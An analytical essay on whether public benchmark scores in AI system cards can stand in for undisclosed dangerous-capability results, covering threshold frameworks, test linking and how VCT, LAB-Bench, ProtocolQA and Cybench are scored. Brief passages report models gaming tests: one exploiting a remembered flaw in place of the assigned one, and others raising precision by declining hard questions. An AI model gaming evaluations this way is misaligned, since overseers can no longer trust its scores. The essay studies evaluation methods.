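# Public benchmarks in AI system cards as a way to compare models whose dangerous-capability tests are private

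## System cards, capability thresholds and undisclosed models

A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the safety tests it ran and the decisions it based on them. Most cards include both tests that several organisations can run and tests that only the developer or its contractors can run. If outsiders do not know how a model did on its developer's private tests, its score on a shared test may be the only number they can use to compare it with models whose private results they do know.

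Two system cards from September 2026 show what these documents contain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the most capable model OpenAI had widely released at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers a single model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. The parts relevant here are about dangerous capabilities, though much of each card covers other topics, such as resistance to manipulation or behaviour towards teenagers.

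### Thresholds and safeguards

Those parts are hard to understand without the developer's safety framework, a standing policy that names the dangerous abilities the company watches for and describes what it will do when a model acquires them. A framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "Critical" level creates a route to such harm that has no precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before a High model is released, and during the development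 of a Critical model whether or not it plans to release it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise matches thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic's card labels the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel weapons).

| Threshold | Ability that defines it | Main safeguards in the framework | Determination in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
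| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls, and protection against misuse before release | Astra: treated as High |
| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Astra: not reached |
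| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential | Filters on harmful exchanges, access controls, bug bounties, protection against theft of the model | Mythos 5.1: treated as CB-1 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitutes for the scarce experts whom the development of novel weapons requires | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses | Mythos 5.1: not reached |

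OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds roughly correspond to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, but the definitions differ. For instance, an AI system that carried out the full engineering cycle for a known, regulated pathogen would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, while Anthropic reserves CB-2 for novel weapons. The two companies could therefore place the same model differently without either making a mistake.

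The frameworks also change. Anthropic's current version took effect in July 2026 and is the fourth revision since February. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the Critical levels.

### How developers reach a threshold determination

A threshold determination is a developer's published judgement on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. At OpenAI, the process starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score the company sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached that level. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls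 a deep dive. This might be expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and assess its answers, or laboratory studies with human participants, or testing by an outside body. The panel then sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

OpenAI ran Astra on four automated tests tied to the High level in biology, and the model scored above the indicative threshold on three. Two of those three may be near saturation, where models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and said further laboratory trials might change that conclusion. On the four tests OpenAI now uses for the Critical level, Astra did not reach any threshold.

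The cybersecurity judgement took longer to settle. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra's status was therefore still unsettled in mid-August, three weeks before the card recorded it as Critical.

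Anthropic uses automated tests, expert red teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much more people can accomplish with a model's help than without it. Its red teamers in biology and chemistry rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the insight of a world-leading expert, and none of them gave it a 4. Separately, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with a language-model specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the other teams' plans, and one team without a plant-disease expert beat a team with one on every measure.

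Mythos 5.1 passed the marks Anthropic had set for notable capability on both of the automated tests that the company ties to CB-2. But Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. It relied largely on red teaming, in which experts saw few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and errors that only someone with expertise would catch. The company describes its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for the decision.

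Test scores mattered even less for the threshold on automated AI research. Anthropic did not run its older research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. The company gave the most weight to its staff's daily experience of working with the model, which did not suggest that the model could replace them.

This makes it harder for outsiders to fill gaps in what developers disclose. Another score might predict a missing test score, but deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is a judgement, and some of the evidence behind it was never scored.

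### Public, on-request and private tests

A public benchmark is a test with a published design that more than one organisation can run. Anyone can download the questions for some benchmarks, while for others the makers provide them only on request. A private evaluation is a test that only the developer or its contractors can run, with questions that outsiders cannot see.

Astra's four High-level biology tests include both kinds. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplied the virology questions. Another test adapts ProtocolQA, a benchmark of laboratory protocols from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI built the other two, one with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and one from procedures PhD scientists had used in their own laboratories. Anthropic's card also reports a SecureBio virology test, under the name Virology Capabilities Test,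 so the two companies' cards overlap there.

One reason to keep a test private is contamination, which happens when test material, or something close to it, gets into a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it was supposed to work out. OpenAI suspects this happened with ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models try to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra got full marks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and exploited that. OpenAI therefore built an internal version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Anthropic says it is confident in two biology tests it ran with the company Dyno Therapeutics because their sequences and objectives are unpublished, so the model cannot have seen them.

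Another reason for keeping the tests private is that publishing a detailed question about a dangerous procedure, along with its answer, could teach readers the procedure. Anthropic's policy allows it to withhold material from its risk reports (broader assessments that it publishes every three to six months) where disclosure could enable harm, and OpenAI's framework allows it to redact test results for safety.

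Companies may also keep tests private for commercial reasons. Anthropic's policy protects trade secrets and contractual obligations to third parties. CoBench, one of Anthropic's internal evaluations, places a model inside a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and staff messages and asks it to diagnose faults that engineers later solved. Publishing the questions would reveal much of that internal material.

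These are decent reasons, but keeping a test private means that outsiders cannot check whether it measures what its maker believes it measures, or run it on a competitor's model.

### Three kinds of undisclosed model

Here, an undisclosed model is one for which outsiders lack a threshold determination or the private results behind it. Such a model may still have millions of users.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world at the time for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. Its authors wrote that, as far as they knew, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety tests. They said OpenAI had been releasing Pro models without system cards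 since at least o3-pro, an earlier model.

Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI may have tested Pro even though it published no card for it. The company's framework applies to a release only if the model could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not already address. OpenAI may have decided that its work on Thinking also covered Pro, but it published no determination for Pro that outsiders could check.

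A developer can also publish a card and leave out the determination. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' safety testing, includes one card with results on four shared tests of biological and chemical knowledge, but the entry under "safety framework classification" is "None". Readers therefore can't relate that card's public scores to a classification.

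**Released with private results missing.** The developer publishes its conclusion but withholds some of the evidence. Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 has not dramatically accelerated AI research rests partly on internal measures, many of which the company redacted from its August 2026 risk report as too sensitive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before release and also used a source of information that it could not disclose. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the nonpublic evidence its reviewers saw for an earlier risk report, including five passages missing from the public text and some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic's policy commits the company to disclosing that each redaction exists, so readers of its risk reports can see where material is missing. The table of contents in one Anthropic risk report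 lists an appendix with a redacted title.

Many omissions have more ordinary causes. Developers retire tests that have become too easy, as OpenAI did with two of its older cybersecurity evaluations before Astra. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier of capabilities, and it may say little about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. These omissions need not be evasive, but the same information is still missing.

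Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discussed two models it called "Model 1" and "Model 2". The Mythos 5.1 card states that both are distinct from Mythos 5.1 and that Anthropic has no plans to release them publicly. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks.

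Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. This requirement covers risks from misaligned behaviour and automated research, but not from chemical and biological capabilities while the model stays in-house. Anthropic could therefore leave the CB-1 and CB-2 evidence for such a model unpublished without breaching the policy.

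How much outsiders can do about the gap depends on their access to the model. Anyone with an account could have run a downloadable benchmark on GPT-5.4 Pro, though refusals might have lowered its score. Only Anthropic and testers to whom it gives access can run one on Model 2, so the public learns the model's score, even on a public benchmark, only if one of them publishes it.

Suppose an undisclosed model has a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, as do Astra and Mythos 5.1, whose determinations are public. Can the score on this shared test replace the missing result from the undisclosed model's private dangerous-capability tests?

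## The argument from a shared test to a hidden result

The usual way to attempt this is by comparison. An outsider takes a known model, meaning one whose private results or threshold determination are public, and sets its score on the shared test beside the undisclosed model's. If the undisclosed model scores higher, the outsider infers that it would also score higher on the private test, and perhaps that it has reached the same capability threshold. This inference has four premises:

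1. The known model and the undisclosed model took the same public test.
2. They took it under the same conditions.
3. Across models, the public score predicts the private score.
4. The private score bears on the capability threshold in the same way for both models.

One premise of the argument is that the test was the same, but two developers can report scores under one benchmark's name after using different questions from it or different answer formats. A higher score may then only mean that the questions were easier.

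Test conditions include elicitation, which is everything a tester does to draw out a model's ability, such as giving it tools or several attempts. If one model had ten attempts at each question and the other had one, the gap between their scores partly reflects the number of attempts. The known models' private results also have to come from comparable conditions, or the outsider will infer the wrong relationship between the public benchmark and the private test.

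Even a perfectly measured public score is of little use unless models that do well on the public test also tend to do well on the private one. A quiz on published virology and a long planning task may require different abilities, and a developer could improve a model's performance on one without much changing its performance on the other.

If the last premise is false, an outsider could know the private score exactly and still get the determination wrong. Mythos 5.1's scores on the two automated CB-2 tests, for example, would have pointed to the wrong determination.

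### A worked example

Suppose models A and B have taken a public test and a private one, while model C has taken only the public one. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 30 |
| C | 45 | Unknown |

A and B each score 20 points lower on the private test than on the public one. If the same gap holds for C, its predicted private score is 25. If the capability threshold is 28, C appears to be below it.

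Now suppose C's tester used different tools and a different number of attempts, so that its public score could be off by up to 5 points. Under matching conditions, C might have scored anywhere from 40 to 50, so the prediction ranges from 20 to 30. An outsider can no longer tell whether C passes the threshold of 28, because an error of only 3 points would be enough to bring C up to it.

An error in C's public score also shifts the prediction more when private scores rise steeply with public ones. If A and B had scored 10 and 40 on the private test, C's predicted score would still be 25, but each additional public point would raise the prediction by three points. The same 5-point error, in either direction, could then put the prediction anywhere from 10 to 40.

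Errors of this size can occur even when test conditions are the same. If 100 questions are drawn at random from a larger pool and a model answers about half of them correctly, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points from the choice of questions alone.

The example also makes the argument look stronger than it is. A straight line fits any two points, so with only A and B, the public score seems to predict the private one perfectly, however the two are really related. Suppose that a larger set of known models scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the 5 points were the standard error of C's public score instead of a hard limit. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the combined standard error is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points. C then has roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring 28 or more.

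The answer could also change if the tests or thresholds differ. If C took an easier version of the public test, on which A and B would have scored 50 and 60, then its 45 puts it below A and its predicted private score is 15. If C's developer set the threshold at 22, a private score of 25 would exceed it.

### Anchor tests

Examiners have worked on a similar problem for about a century, because people who compete for the same places often take different tests. Statistical methods that relate scores on one test to scores on another are called linking. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces the strictest kind, equating, to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for military recruits in the First World War. The test had several versions to prevent cheating, and examiners had to check that none was harder than the others.

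The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) compares linking test scores with converting temperatures. 35 degrees Celsius is always 95 degrees Fahrenheit, but two reading tests may emphasise different skills, so any conversion between their scores is an estimate.

The most direct way to make that estimate is to give both tests to one group of people. When that isn't practical, examiners can give tests X and A to one group and tests Y and A to another. The shared test, A, is called an anchor test. Scores on A show how far the groups differ in ability, so a statistician can separate that difference from a difference in difficulty between X and Y. The SAT, an American college admissions test, began linking its editions this way in 1941.

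A public benchmark could serve as the anchor for AI models. Suppose OpenAI's models have taken its private biology test, Anthropic's models have taken a different private test, and both companies' models have taken the Virology Capabilities Test. If the companies published all these scores, an outsider could try to convert results on one private test to the scale of the other.

The conversion would still rest on assumptions about results that nobody has seen. Moses describes two common approaches:

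- A statistician can chain two conversions together, from X to the anchor and from the anchor to Y. This assumes that each conversion would hold for both groups.
- A statistician can use the anchor to project how each group would have scored on the test it didn't take. This assumes that test-takers with the same anchor score would have a similar spread of results on that test, whichever group they came from.

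An examiner can't correlate X and Y directly with this design. As the National Research Council points out, the examiner can only check whether X and Y correlate similarly with the anchor. The anchor should also have the same content as the tests it connects, a condition that is hard to meet if the anchor is a set of written virology questions and one of the private evaluations is a trial with human participants.

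The worked example is simpler because A and B have scores on both tests and only C's private score is missing. But if A and B are OpenAI models and C is an Anthropic model, 25 is an estimate of C's score on OpenAI's private test. Estimating the result that Anthropic withheld would require a second link, to Anthropic's test.

In one respect, these methods suit AI models better than students. Students tire over two long exams, and the first may give away answers to the second, but testers can run a model on any number of tests and start afresh each time. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) takes advantage of this by splitting large benchmarks into subsets and using models that answered every subset as the anchors. *Position* (2023), a paper on applying human testing methods to AI, suggests aligning benchmarks through common questions or common test-takers. Item response models and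 the Epoch Capabilities Index extend the idea to many benchmarks at once. Being able to test a model repeatedly doesn't remove the obstacle with private evaluations, which is access.

### Equating, concordance and prediction

*Linking and Equating* (Holland and Dorans, 2006) treats equating as the strongest form of linking. A testing company builds two forms of one exam to the same specification, finds that one is slightly harder, and adjusts the scores to compensate. Users can then treat scores from the two forms as interchangeable.

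A concordance lines up the scales of two different tests that have similar purposes, such as the SAT and its rival, the ACT. It pairs scores that hold the same position in their respective distributions. In its simplest, linear form:

concordant private score = private mean + (private SD ÷ public SD) × (public score − public mean)

Here SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread.

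A prediction is the best estimate of one score given the other. Its linear formula adds the correlation between the tests, r:

predicted private score = private mean + r × (private SD ÷ public SD) × (public score − public mean)

The two formulas agree only when the correlation r is 1. As the correlation weakens, the prediction moves towards the average, because a high public score is then weaker evidence of a high private one.

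The choice between concordance and prediction can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. Suppose the public test has a mean of 45 across many models, the private test has a mean of 25, and both have a standard deviation of 10. For a model that scores 49 on the public test, the concordance gives a private score of 29. If the correlation between the tests, r, is 0.6, the prediction is 27.4. Only the concordance puts the model above a threshold of 28.

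The argument about undisclosed models depends on predicting a model's missing score on the private test as accurately as possible from its score on the public one. To make that prediction, an outsider needs several other models with published scores on both tests. The prediction works best when those models are similar to the one whose score is missing.

If two tests have a correlation of r, a linear prediction of scores on one from scores on the other reduces the typical error by 1 − √(1 − r²), compared with guessing the average for everyone. Moses reports that the measurement researcher Neil Dorans proposed that examiners produce concordances only for tests that correlate at 0.866 or more, where this reduction reaches 50%. At a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is 20%.

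Even school tests in the same subject can fall short of Dorans's threshold. When Virginia changed its commercial school test in 1997, the old and new eighth-grade mathematics tests correlated at .81 in a sample of 596 students, which corresponds to a reduction in uncertainty of about 41%. A virology benchmark and a private trial of weapons-related uplift have much less in common than two mathematics tests for the same age group, so I would not assume their correlation is higher.

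Public and private test scores may correlate strongly across several generations of AI models because those models vary widely in ability. That wouldn't mean the public test can distinguish between two recent models with similar scores.

### What equating would require

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) uses five requirements for equating tests. The table compares each requirement with the best that a public benchmark and a private evaluation could plausibly achieve.

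| Requirement | Meaning | Best case for a public and a private test |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability | A partial match, closest where a developer adapts a public benchmark for private use |
| Equal reliability | Both scores contain similar amounts of random error | Achievable with enough questions and repeated runs, though outsiders can check only the public test |
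| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score | Achievable with a concordance, but not with a prediction |
| Equity | Test-takers at any level of ability have no reason to prefer either test | Unlikely, since a model may have seen the public questions in training |
| Invariance across groups | The same conversion holds for every group of test-takers | Unknown until models from several developers have taken both tests |

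These standards are strict even for school exams, and Moses describes them as aspirations that real tests rarely meet in full. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on the list, treats equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. Moses's own version adds equal conditions of measurement. A single organisation could nearly meet this standard on the public test by running every model itself.

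Invariance matters most here because the model whose result is undisclosed may come from a different group than the known ones. Dorans and Holland warn that when two tests are not equatable, the link between them may differ from one population to another. For example, the link between the ACT and the SAT differs for men and women, largely because mathematics made up 25% of the ACT score and 50% of the SAT score being compared. The link between a public benchmark and a private test could likewise differ between two developers' models if one developer's models were better at recalling biology and the other's at carrying out long tasks.

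Training can produce a similar bias. The National Research Council considers a state whose curriculum closely follows test A but not test B. Its students do unusually well on A, so a link based on them pairs high A scores with modest B scores. That link underestimates how well students elsewhere would do on B, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the error. By the same reasoning, a link based on models trained heavily for a public benchmark would underestimate the private score of a model without that training, and underestimating a dangerous capability is more worrying than overestimating it.

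Links between tests also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores on the state tests rose somewhat more than scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes national test, as teaching came to match the state tests. A link made before that change would therefore overestimate later NAEP scores. Developers could cause the same problem by optimising each new model for familiar benchmarks.

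Small changes in conditions can also add up. NAEP's 1986 reading results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds after NAEP changed how it measured reading. Later studies found several very small effects, none big enough to explain the drop by itself.

Links between tests tend to work better for averages than for individual scores, and a model's undisclosed result is an individual score. A 1998 study linked state mathematics tests to NAEP in four states. Even with samples of about 1,900 to 2,400 students, the 95% confidence interval for a student's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide. An outsider comparing AI models may have only a handful of models with known results.

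Classification can be even less accurate near the top of a scale. Among Iowa fourth-graders who took both NAEP and the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, the two tests gave different achievement levels to at least two-thirds of the students in the advanced category. Errors at the top matter most because capability thresholds usually concern the most capable models.

Even a perfect link between scores would not establish what they mean. Brennan, a measurement specialist at the University of Iowa, discusses a longer list of requirements, including "same inferences". Two developers fail that requirement if one concludes from a private score that it needs stronger safeguards and the other concludes from the same score that it needs to run more tests.

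### Three weaker conclusions

An outsider who can't defend a predicted score may still be able to defend something more modest.

Ranking the models by public score would place C between A and B on the private test without estimating its score. This requires only that models with higher public scores also have higher private ones, not that the relationship be linear. In the worked example, the ranking barely holds under the 5-point error, since C's public score stays between 40 and 50. But it doesn't show which side of the threshold C falls on, because A's private score is below 28 and B's is above. It would show this only if the known models ranked above and below C were on the same side of the threshold.

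A lower bound can be estimated because many testing errors, such as poor prompts, missing tools and refusals, usually make a model score below its ability. If C scored 45 under conditions no more generous than those A and B had, it could probably have scored at least 45 under theirs, and its predicted private score is at least 25. If C had scored 50, the bound would have been 30, which is over the threshold.

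A public score isn't a reliable lower bound on a model's ability if contamination or luck may have inflated it, and luck matters more on a short test. Inferring a lower bound on the private test from one on the public test also depends on how the two tests are related. A lower bound can suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can never show that the model hasn't.

The most practical conclusion may be that C is at least as capable as a model whose developer has already placed it over the threshold. This requires no private scores, only the known model's public score and its developer's determination. If B is over the threshold and scores 50 on the public test, and C scores 60, C is still ahead even if its score is reduced by 5 points. The case is stronger if C also matches or beats B on the other shared tests in the same area, because a lead on one benchmark could reflect a narrow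 skill.

The conclusion we can draw from such a comparison depends on why B received its determination. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology partly as a precaution, so if another model matched Astra, that would be a reason to apply the same precaution to it, but wouldn't prove that it could help a novice create a biological threat. A low score may only mean that the tester failed to bring out what a model can do, so it is much harder to defend the reverse argument, that C must be safe because it scores below a model that hasn't reached the threshold.

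## How LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench work

All of these arguments require scores from both models on the same test. Developers often report scores on LAB-Bench, its subset ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and Cybench, which covers hacking. A score of 50% means something different on each because each has its own rule for what counts as a correct answer.

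### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse released LAB-Bench (the Language Agent Biology Benchmark) in July 2024. Most science tests for AI at the time measured knowledge. FutureHouse wanted to know whether a model could do everyday research tasks, such as finding a result in a paper or reading a figure (Rodriques, 2024, *LAB-Bench*). Its goal was to automate science, so the benchmark measures how useful a model is to biologists in general, not how dangerous it is.

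The full LAB-Bench has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. FutureHouse published about 80% of them and withheld the rest. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the withheld ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, the documentation for a free version of the test, lists the size of each public subset.

| Subset | What the model has to do | Public questions |
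|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Find results in research papers and reason about them | 199 |
| SuppQA | Find information in the supplements to papers | 82 |
| FigQA | Interpret scientific figures | 181 |
| TableQA | Interpret tables | 244 |
| DbQA | Retrieve entries from biological databases | 520 |
| ProtocolQA | Find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure | 108 |
| SeqQA | Work with DNA and protein sequences | 600 |
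| Cloning Scenarios | Reason through a multi-step plan for copying and joining DNA | 33 |

These add up to 1,967 questions, of which DbQA and SeqQA make up 57%. A simple average across them would mostly reflect how well a model searches databases and handles sequences, so a single "LAB-Bench score" is hard to interpret unless the card lists the subsets used. FutureHouse's original results come from the full set, which nobody else can run.

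Each question includes the option "Insufficient information", which lets a model decline to answer. The three scores are accuracy, the share of all questions the model gets right; coverage, the share it attempts; and precision, the share of attempted questions it gets right. Suppose one model attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 45 right, while another attempts all 100 and gets 50 right. The first model has higher precision (75% against 50%) but lower accuracy (45% against 50%).

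On LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios, Rodriques saw some models achieve better-than-chance precision by declining the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones, without being able to work out any of the answers. Multiple choice also helps a model that can eliminate unlikely options but couldn't have produced the right answer itself.

The human baseline has problems too. FutureHouse let its human test-takers use any tool except AI chatbots but gave the models no tools, which put the models at a disadvantage on questions about databases and sequences. The Cloning Scenarios were so laborious that the human evaluators often didn't think them worth answering. Rodriques therefore warned that the human baseline for these questions might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the benchmark's successor, repeats the warning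 and reports that models have passed the human score on the Cloning Scenarios.

### ProtocolQA

A protocol is the written instructions for a laboratory procedure. To write a ProtocolQA question, the author takes a published protocol, inserts an error, and describes the failed result it would cause. The model then has to work out what to change.

In an invented example, a protocol for growing baker's yeast calls for an incubator at 30 degrees Celsius, and the question writer changes this to 60. The writer adds that nothing has grown in the dishes after three days. A model that uses the fact that yeast dies at 60 degrees would choose the option to lower the temperature rather than the option to use larger dishes.

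A model could also answer this correctly by comparing the question with a memorized copy of the published protocol. Withholding the question wouldn't prevent that, because the original protocol is public.

FutureHouse's version of ProtocolQA is multiple-choice, but OpenAI wrote an open-ended version for its own system cards. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, a 2025 commentary from AI Frontiers, puts the average score of human experts at 79%. Because there are only 108 public questions, a score near 79% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a model that scores 75% isn't clearly worse than the experts.

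### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It measures how well a model helps with practical virology lab problems, especially those whose answers virologists share in conversation but rarely write down. It covers methods that could serve both beneficial and harmful research. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, which any biologist might know, and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

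According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. Of these, 221 include an image, so a text-only model can attempt less than a third of the test.

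VCT scores look low mainly because of the scoring rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the format SecureBio recommends, in which each question has four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

An invented question about baking shows how strict this is. A baker's dough has not risen after three hours. Which of these statements are true?

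- A. The yeast may have been too old.
- B. Very hot water may have killed the yeast.
- C. A cold kitchen would slow the rise.
- D. More salt would have made the dough rise faster.
- E. Dough cannot rise unless the baker adds sugar.

The correct answer is A, B and C. Someone who selects only A and B scores zero, and so does someone who selects A, B, C and E, even though each has judged four of the five statements correctly.

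Under the all-or-nothing rule, the test-taker can select or leave each of the five statements, which gives 2⁵, or 32, possible answers. A random guess therefore succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% if the test-taker had to pick the one true statement out of five.

| Statements | Chance score, choosing one answer | Chance score, all-or-nothing | All-or-nothing score if 80% reliable on each statement | All-or-nothing score if 90% reliable on each statement |
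|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% | 41% | 66% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.1% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

The last two columns assume that the test-taker judges every statement independently and with the same reliability. That's unrealistic, since someone who misunderstands the experiment will probably get several statements wrong at once, but it shows how the rule magnifies differences in reliability. On a question with five statements, going from 80% to 90% reliability raises the score from 33% to 59%, which helps separate strong models. The rule also makes the test unexpectedly hard. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) note that models do worse in this format than when they have to write out their own answers.

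Expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions that SecureBio matched to each expert's own areas of expertise. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

The virologists could have averaged 22.1% on the VCT while judging most statements correctly, because a question counts only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If every question had five statements, someone who judged each one correctly 74% of the time would get about that score. Comparing 22.1% on the VCT with 79% on ProtocolQA also doesn't show that virologists know less about their field than other biologists do about theirs. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*,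 point out that the baseline belongs to the all-or-nothing format, so it isn't a fair comparison for a model that took an easier one.

The baseline also depends on whether the official answers, each the consensus of a few virologists, are right. SecureBio concluded from the low average that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying that consensus, and that leading models were surprisingly good at it. But it also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and began to ask how to measure progress where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. If some official answers are wrong, a perfect virologist would score below 100% by an unknown amount.

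Each expert took a different selection of questions, so SecureBio also compares a model with each expert on that expert's selection. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their selections. The percentile is a fairer way to compare a model with humans, but the overall score is more useful for comparing models with each other.

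Unlike LAB-Bench, the VCT isn't fully public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose safety fund supported the test, says in *Latest from the FMF* that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology can access the questions. The VCT can therefore serve as an anchor test, but ordinary readers of a system card can't look up the questions or check the score.

This restriction helps keep questions off the public internet, where a few participants in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues came across LAB-Bench questions posted in full. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its tests and shares some questions with nobody. It regularly compares models' scores on these questions with their scores on the shared ones. FutureHouse planned to do the same with the 20% of LAB-Bench questions it withheld.

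### Cybench

Researchers at Stanford University released *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) in August 2024, with 40 tasks taken from four capture-the-flag competitions. In these competitions, teams break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and the analysis of digital evidence.

The model works in a simulated computer with common security tools installed. It enters one command at a time, using each result to choose the next, until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it doesn't. The flag is a long, arbitrary string, so a model has practically no chance of scoring by guessing.

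Cybench rates each task by its first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the competition, and gives no average human score as a baseline. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they predicted difficulty for the AI models of 2024 very well. Of the tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one of the eight models. Without guidance, no model solved a task with a longer first solve time.

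First solve times are harder to compare across competitions. Zhang, Perry and colleagues list 17 tasks from a HackTheBox competition with 4,493 teams and two from HKCert, which had a little over 500. The fastest of thousands of teams is likely to be quicker than the fastest of hundreds, so a task first solved in an hour at the HackTheBox competition may be harder than one first solved in an hour at HKCert.

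A model can take Cybench in two modes. In unguided mode, it receives a description of the task and some starting files, and must find the flag by itself. In subtask mode, it answers a series of questions that lead to the flag, such as which file contains a flaw. The answer to the last question is always the flag.

Subtask mode produces two scores, one for whether the model found the flag with guidance and one for the share of questions it answered correctly. On a task about a website with a faulty login system, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, which asks for the flag, so it got full marks for the flag and 80% for the subtasks. Neither score shows whether it could have found the flag without help.

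The choice of score can change which model comes first, as these results from 2024 show.

| Model | Flags found unguided | Flags found with guidance | Subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

Each of the three models scores highest in one column. The unguided scores also differ by at most three tasks. Of the 40 tasks, each worth 2.5 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven, GPT-4o five and o1-preview four.

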